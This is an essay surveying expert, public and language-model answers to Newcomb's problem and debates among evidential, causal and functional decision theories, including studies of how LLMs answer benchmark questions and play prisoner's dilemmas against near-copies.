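David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. One question asked whether they accepted or leaned towards taking one box or two in Newcomb's problem. The table combines PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 with figures from two LessWrong posts, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*:

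| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% |
| All philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Philosophers at departments like those of 2009, 2020 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| All decision theory specialists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Specialists at departments like those of 2009, 2020 | 22 | 23% | 73% |

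The 2009 totals include people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem. More than half of the undergraduates didn't know it. The 2020 totals exclude such people, who made up 714 of the 1,785 respondents. Of the remaining 1,071, 31% gave some other answer, such as that they were undecided.

PhilPeople warns against comparing the overall results of the 2009 and 2020 surveys, because they covered different populations. It is better to compare the 2009 results with those from similar departments in 2020. Among philosophers in these departments who chose either one box or two in Newcomb's problem, about 60% chose two in 2009 and about 61% did in 2020. The split barely changed over eleven years of further debate, which included the publication of FDT.

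Support for two-boxing among specialists seems to have grown. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem and suggests that the field may have got worse. But there were only 22 specialists, and the rise would have disappeared if three of them had answered differently. Two of the 22 were undecided, and one accepted a combination of views.

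Specialists agree with each other much more than philosophers in general do. Studying the problem may lead people to two-boxing, or people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to become decision theorists. The figures fit both explanations. Among the other specialities, only aesthetics and ancient Greek and Roman philosophy favoured one-boxing, with 14 and 17 respondents. The post's author guesses, with little confidence, that these philosophers have had less contact with the culture of analytic philosophy and so answer more like the general public.

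### What everyone else answers

The public's answer to Newcomb's problem is hard to determine. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects three older polls in which most respondents chose one box. In 1974, 483 of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem said they would take one box. So did 17 of 19 people in a 1979 experiment, and 26 of 40 in a 1992 experiment in which a computer program made the predictions.

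The same work describes two new experiments that use Joyce's version of the problem, with the $1,000 offer and the bank account. A game show host replaces the psychologist, and the predictions come from a machine that has never made a mistake. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, which corresponds to taking one box. In the second, 61 of 92 accepted it.

The researchers had changed very little between the two experiments. They added a sentence explaining that the machine collects its information before the show, so that fewer people would think their choice could affect the past. They recruited participants through a different website. They also asked four comprehension questions instead of two. The original questions covered only the outcomes in which the machine was right, while the new ones also made people think about what they would get if it was wrong. The researchers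 suspect that this mattered most, but they can't be sure because they made all the changes at once. In both experiments, they excluded about 70% of participants for failing checks of attention, instructions or comprehension.

This undermines the idea that philosophers naturally start as one-boxers and are later talked into two-boxing. Dai imagined that the result of reflection could depend on the order in which someone met the arguments. Here, an even smaller difference, in which outcomes people had in mind, may have reversed the majority.

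The researchers also examined people's reasons. Supporters of CDT defend Joyce's Rachel, who takes the $1,000 while wishing she were the type to refuse it, by distinguishing good news from good choices. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of what they had chosen. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 who had taken the $1,000 said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it. These participants gave CDT's answer without drawing the distinction that its defenders rely on, so people can agree about which boxes to take without agreeing about decision theory.

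### Does expert opinion count against FDT?

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* uses expert opinion as an argument against FDT. By its author's count, no academic decision theorist accepts the theory. He had originally allowed for Ben Levinstein, who wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares, as a possible exception, but then found out that Levinstein doesn't accept it either. He thinks we should be sceptical of a view that nearly all the relevant experts reject after long consideration, particularly when they have published their reasons. He adds that many newcomers like something close to FDT, so its supporters need to explain why people who know more about the subject don't.

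The count is informal, but the pattern is clear without an exact figure. The surveys support it only indirectly, because they asked how many boxes respondents would take in Newcomb's problem, not which theory they accept. About a fifth of specialists take one box, and if the count is right, they do so for some reason other than FDT, such as accepting EDT. Specialists seem to be much more united against FDT than in favour of CDT.

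One reply is that agreement among decision theorists is weaker evidence than it seems, because people already inclined towards the shared view may be more likely to enter the field. Specialists in the philosophy of religion are far more likely to believe in God than philosophers as a whole, of whom only 19% accepted or leaned towards theism in PhilPeople's 2020 results. Few atheists are troubled by this, because believers have more reason to specialize in the subject. Decision theorists have also read the same books and taught each other's students, which further weakens the evidence from their agreement. But this reply isn't a reason to accept FDT, and it applies just as well to people who learned decision theory on LessWrong.

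Another reply is that the two groups are answering different questions. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2009 results, one participant suggested that philosophers ask which decision wins, while LessWrong's readers ask which theory wins. If so, much of the disagreement is only apparent. But a defender of timeless decision theory answered that he was comparing decisions too, and considered two-boxing the wrong one. Supporters who agree with him can't explain their disagreement with the experts as a difference in questions.

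Some people think the dispute comes from different views of personal identity, with one-boxers identifying with the algorithm they run and two-boxers with their bodies. The 2020 survey gives a little evidence against this. Of the 18 decision theorists who answered a question about what makes someone the same person over time, 67% favoured a psychological account, compared with 44% of philosophers generally. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* concludes that either this explanation is wrong or these specialists haven't fully worked out what their view of identity implies.

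In 2026 the two sides also disagreed about whose opinion should count. The critic of functional decision theory (FDT) counts academic decision theorists. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gives academic philosophers little authority on the question. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, his review of Anthropic's document setting out the values it wants its AI model Claude to have, he says that almost all of them have contributed nothing to work on AI. He writes that FDT "has open problems within it, but it is correct", that its rivals are wrong, and that all the arguments to the contrary are quite poor. He thinks adding an explicit discussion of FDT is the most important available improvement to Anthropic's document.

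A reader who shares much of his outlook thought he was claiming too much. This reader understood researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to be fairly confident that the correct theory belongs to the logical family, but to see FDT as one attempt to formalise it, with known problems. The reader thought that telling Claude to follow FDT exactly would probably be dangerous, and that it would be better to describe what a good theory should achieve and explain why it matters.

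The reader's version is easier to defend, since how to determine what depends on an agent's decision function is still an open problem for FDT. It is reasonable to be confident that a good theory will recommend that exact copies cooperate, but many theories could meet that requirement.

To support the point, the reader had Claude collect statements by researchers who work on these theories. Claude reported a consensus that FDT and UDT are the right direction, though with major problems still open. It included Dai in this consensus while quoting his doubt that UDT is even on the right track, so even the theories' own developers are less united than the summary suggests. It would also be odd to give these developers more weight than academics on the ground that academics select each other. The developers are also a selected group, since people who doubted the whole approach were unlikely to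 spend years working on it.

### Causal decision theorists disagree too

Specialists are less united than they appear in the surveys. Most agree about Newcomb's problem, but they disagree about cases where a CDT agent's growing confidence that she will perform an act gives her a reason not to.

Gibbard and Harper described the best-known case, *Death in Damascus*, in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already decided whether to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. If they are in the same city, the man dies.

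Suppose that the prediction is 99% accurate, that survival is worth $1,000,000 to the man and that the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000. Let *q* be his credence that Death is in Aleppo:

- Stay in Damascus: *q* × $1,000,000.
- Go to Aleppo: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

If he is nearly certain that he will stay, *q* is about 0.01. Staying is then worth $10,000 and going is worth $989,000, so CDT tells him to go. Once he is nearly certain that he will go, *q* is about 0.99. Staying is then worth $990,000 and going is worth $9,000, so CDT tells him to stay. EDT and FDT agents avoid this reversal because they expect a 1% chance of survival in either city, so they stay and save the fare.

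Gibbard and Harper attributed the instability to the situation, not the theory. Later causal theorists, including Skyrms and Joyce, modelled deliberation as a gradual process. As the man leans towards one city, he revises *q*, which pushes him back towards the other. He stops revising when *q* is 0.4995, where both acts are worth $499,500. Joyce holds that he may then rationally do either. Some causal theorists are dissatisfied with this answer because it makes the fare irrelevant to which act is permissible.

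Andy Egan's 2007 case *Psychopath Button* has divided them more sharply. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live among them than die. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath, and equally confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. If *c* is his credence that he is a psychopath, the expected value of pressing under CDT is 10(1 − *c*) − 100*c*, which is positive when *c* is below 1/11. Initially *c* is 0.01, so pressing has an expected value of 8.9 and Paul should press, according to CDT. But if pressing would raise *c* to 0.9, he would value having pressed at −89 immediately afterwards. Most people think he shouldn't press.

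A causal theorist who uses Paul's opening credences says he should press the button. Joyce says Paul must first take account of the evidence from his own inclination to press, which raises *c* to 1/11 and leaves him indifferent. Egan concluded that CDT is false, but he didn't return to EDT because he thought it gave the wrong answer about smoking. FDT doesn't seem to avoid the problem if psychopathy is like the smoking lesion, which FDT agents also hold fixed.

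Ralph Wedgwood proposed a theory designed to get both Newcomb's problem and Egan's case right. For each state of the world, it scores an act by how far its outcome is above or below the average for the available acts. It then weights these scores by the probability of each state given the act, as EDT does. Two-boxing scores $500 above average whatever the opaque box contains, so the agent takes both boxes. In Egan's case, Paul does not press the button. But the theory also has counterexamples.

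### Briggs's voting theorem

In 2010 the philosopher Rachael Briggs gave a general reason to expect such counterexamples. Briggs treats a choice as an election in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each act. Each self has the beliefs the agent would have after performing that act, and ranks all the acts by what they would cause. Two conditions on a decision theory then look attractive:

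- If every self prefers one act to another, so should the theory.
- The comparison between two acts should depend only on the selves who perform one or the other, since the rest would have done neither.

Briggs proved that no theory can always meet both. A case with three acts, A, B and C, shows why. Suppose a predictor has arranged the payoffs so that each self regrets her choice:

| Self who performed | Best act | Second | Worst |
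|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | B |
| B | A | B | C |
| C | B | C | A |

The selves who perform A and B both prefer A to B. Under the second condition, only their preferences matter when comparing A and B. Under the first, when only two selves count and they agree, a theory must follow their shared preference. So A is better than B. By the same reasoning, B is better than C, and C is better than A. No theory that ranks acts from best to worst can be consistent with all three results.

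Each of the older theories fails one condition. EDT evaluates each act by the beliefs of the self who performs it, so it meets the second condition. It fails the first in Newcomb's problem, where the self who took one box and the self who took both each think taking both was worth $1,000 more. CDT in effect averages over all the selves, weighting each by how likely the agent thinks it is, so it meets the first condition but fails the second.

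A supporter of EDT or FDT can easily answer the theorem, because she never accepted its first condition, which requires two-boxing. The theorem is a bigger problem for people who hoped further reflection would produce a theory nobody could object to. Reasoners who find both conditions compelling have to give one up, and the proof doesn't show which. Briggs also offered the reassurance that in most real decisions the future selves all rank the acts the same way, and then every plausible theory agrees.

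### Attempts at reconciliation

Some philosophers think the older theories, EDT and CDT, are closer than they look. Simon Huttegger has revived the tickle defence of EDT. In his model of deliberation, an EDT agent keeps learning about her own beliefs and desires. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem based its forecast on her inclinations, then once she knows them, her final act gives her no further evidence about the forecast. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then the same whether she supposes she takes one box or both, so she takes both, as a CDT agent would.

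If Huttegger is right, reflection makes EDT agents agree with CDT agents, which is the sort of process that believers in convergence describe. But the argument works only if the agent's knowledge of herself already includes everything her act could reveal. A predictor who fully simulated her would also have forecast any last-minute change of mind, so her act would still be evidence of the prediction. Agreement between EDT and CDT would also move EDT further from FDT, and many of EDT's supporters like it because following it means taking one box.

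Boris Kment's proposal combines the theories instead. He accepts CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem but thinks that some cases devised by Arif Ahmed favour EDT. In one of them, the agent is sure that the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She must take one of two bets on the proposition that they determined her to take the second:

| | The past determined the second bet | The past did not |
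|---|---|---|
| Take the first bet | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Take the second bet | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The first bet pays $9 more in either column, and nothing she does can change the past, so CDT recommends it. Yet anyone who takes the first bet was not determined to take the second, and so is certain to lose $1, while anyone who takes the second is certain to win $1. Kment's theory values an act by a weighted mixture of causal and evidential considerations, which lets him side with CDT about the boxes and with EDT about the bets.

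A mixture of two decision theories can fit more of people's judgements than either theory alone. That is also a reason for caution, because philosophers who agree to mix the theories may still disagree about the weights, and someone who finds one-boxing obvious will not accept a mixture designed to avoid one-boxing.

### What language models answer

Some people expect advanced AI systems to converge on a decision theory, and there are now some systems to examine. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a set of test questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what EDT recommends in a particular story, and measure how well a model understands the subject. Others ask what someone should do when the theories disagree, and measure which theory the model favours. The models of the time differed considerably on the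 second kind of question, but those that did better on the first kind were more likely to favour EDT.

The researchers considered whether all models might be equally biased towards EDT, with the better ones applying that bias more competently. To test this, they grouped questions about the same story. Even after they controlled for how well a model understood that story, its overall understanding still helped to predict its attitude, so this explanation was not enough.

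According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has since grown to 537 multiple-choice questions, 407 about understanding and 130 about attitudes, and Oesterheld wrote most of them. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Later that year, researchers who work on the benchmark reported that among Anthropic's models, understanding and rejection of CDT's answers had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was 0.55 for OpenAI's models and 0.8 for all models together.

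These figures show a trend away from CDT, but they are weak evidence about which theory is replacing it. Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and found that EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them. On one, modelled on the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although both theories recommend smoking once EDT has the tickle defence. Some questions may also misclassify a model. For example, one question in a discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1* is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone could say no without accepting CDT.

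Models typically say they prefer FDT or UDT to ordinary EDT when asked directly, but how the question is asked affects the answer. Mowshowitz first wrote that Claude affirms FDT as clearly correct, then corrected this to say that Claude doesn't treat FDT as obviously correct when asked neutrally. Another tester found that Anthropic's Fable took two boxes by default but one box when told to ignore the consensus of philosophers. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, however, reports an informal trial in which all the models took one box.

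### What language models do

A model's opinions about decision theory might be unrelated to how it acts. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers for each setting.

When nobody mentioned similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. Six of those eight cooperated more as the score rose, from never at 0% to every time starting at some point between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and often reasoned, as a CDT agent would, that the other player was a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70%, at a score of 80%, but it never cooperated at a score of 100%. The ninth model, the older GPT-4o, mixed cooperation and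 defection throughout.

In their written reasoning, the cooperative models mostly appealed to their own payoff, so they don't seem to have cooperated out of kindness. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but models that agree on this can still disagree about what he would do otherwise. In Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let *s* be the score written as a probability. If the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 0.5. If he otherwise does the opposite of what the agent does, defecting is worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), and cooperating is better only when *s* is above 0.75. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning,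 though the first was much more common.

Their other results suggest that the models weren't applying a settled theory. Some cooperated less when the experimenters described the same information as a measure of difference. Three cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. An EDT agent who knew that the score was noise would ignore it.

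### Why agreement between models proves little

Even if every model eventually came to favour one-boxing and cooperation with near-copies, this would be weak evidence that those answers are correct. The models could come to agree for several other reasons:

- They learn from overlapping text. People who discuss these problems online, especially on LessWrong, are unusually likely to favour one-boxing, and several people suspect that Anthropic's models have learned from them.
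- Companies train some models on the output of others, so an attitude that began in one can spread.
- The people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer the option that makes more money.
- Some models practise tasks alongside other models, which might reward cooperation.

Nobody has established how much each of these contributes. The trend is also hard to interpret because, among Anthropic's flagship models, understanding of decision theory has a correlation of 0.97 with release date, so anything else that changed steadily over the same period would also correlate with it. The correlation across models falls only from 0.8 to 0.78 when the researchers exclude Anthropic's models, but this doesn't rule out a shared source, since the other companies may train on similar text or on Claude's answers.

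It would be more impressive if a model worked out an answer without ever having seen these problems discussed, and if models built in different ways did so independently. Comparing a model's answers after short and long reasoning is a more direct test of reflection. Researchers tried this with recent models, but longer reasoning did little to improve the models' understanding of the subject, and the results were too noisy to show much about their attitudes.

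### Acting without agreement

People who remain unsure which decision theory is correct still have to choose, and they could treat this uncertainty like any other. Suppose an agent has credence *e* in EDT and 1 − *e* in CDT. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing according to EDT and $1,000 less according to CDT. If she weights these differences by her credences, she should take one box when *e* × $979,000 is greater than (1 − *e*) × $1,000, that is, when *e* is above about 0.1%. Even a committed causal theorist would then take one box if she had a little more than 0.1% credence in EDT.

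In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Oesterheld and three co-authors extended this reasoning to an altruistic agent who thinks that the universe is very large and contains many others whose choices correlate with hers. Suppose an act would lose 1 unit of value, but is evidence that each of *N* similar agents will do something worth 2 units by her standards. The act has a value of −1 under CDT and 2*N* − 1 under EDT. If she weights these values by her credence in each theory, she should perform the act when *e*, her credence in EDT, is above 1/(2*N*). With a million similar agents, a credence just over one in two million is enough. MacAskill and his co-authors conclude that such an agent should generally act as EDT recommends, even if she considers CDT much more likely to be correct.

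Some readers will distrust the method because it lets a theory that the agent almost completely rejects determine her decisions. It also assumes that she can compare the stakes under different theories. Both theories express value in dollars or lives, but it isn't obvious that a difference of $1,000 in CDT's formula matters as much as the same difference in EDT's. A natural answer is that the theories agree in everyday cases, such as the student's exam, and that these cases fix a common scale. Someone who thinks that every theory should have equal influence might instead rescale the differences so that each theory has the same amount at stake in each choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would then take one box only if *e* were above ½.

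With a common scale, people who disagree about theory could still agree about many acts. Suppose an agent divides her credence between CDT and FDT and regards burning to death in Bomb as equivalent to losing $10 million. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box if her credence in FDT is above about 0.1%. In Bomb, FDT favours the Left box by less than $100, while CDT favours the Right box by nearly $10 million, so she takes the Right box, which costs $100, unless her credence in FDT is above 99.999%. Two people with credences of 5% and 95% in FDT would therefore make the same choice as each other in both cases. If they rescaled the stakes so that the theories counted equally, they would choose differently from each other in both.
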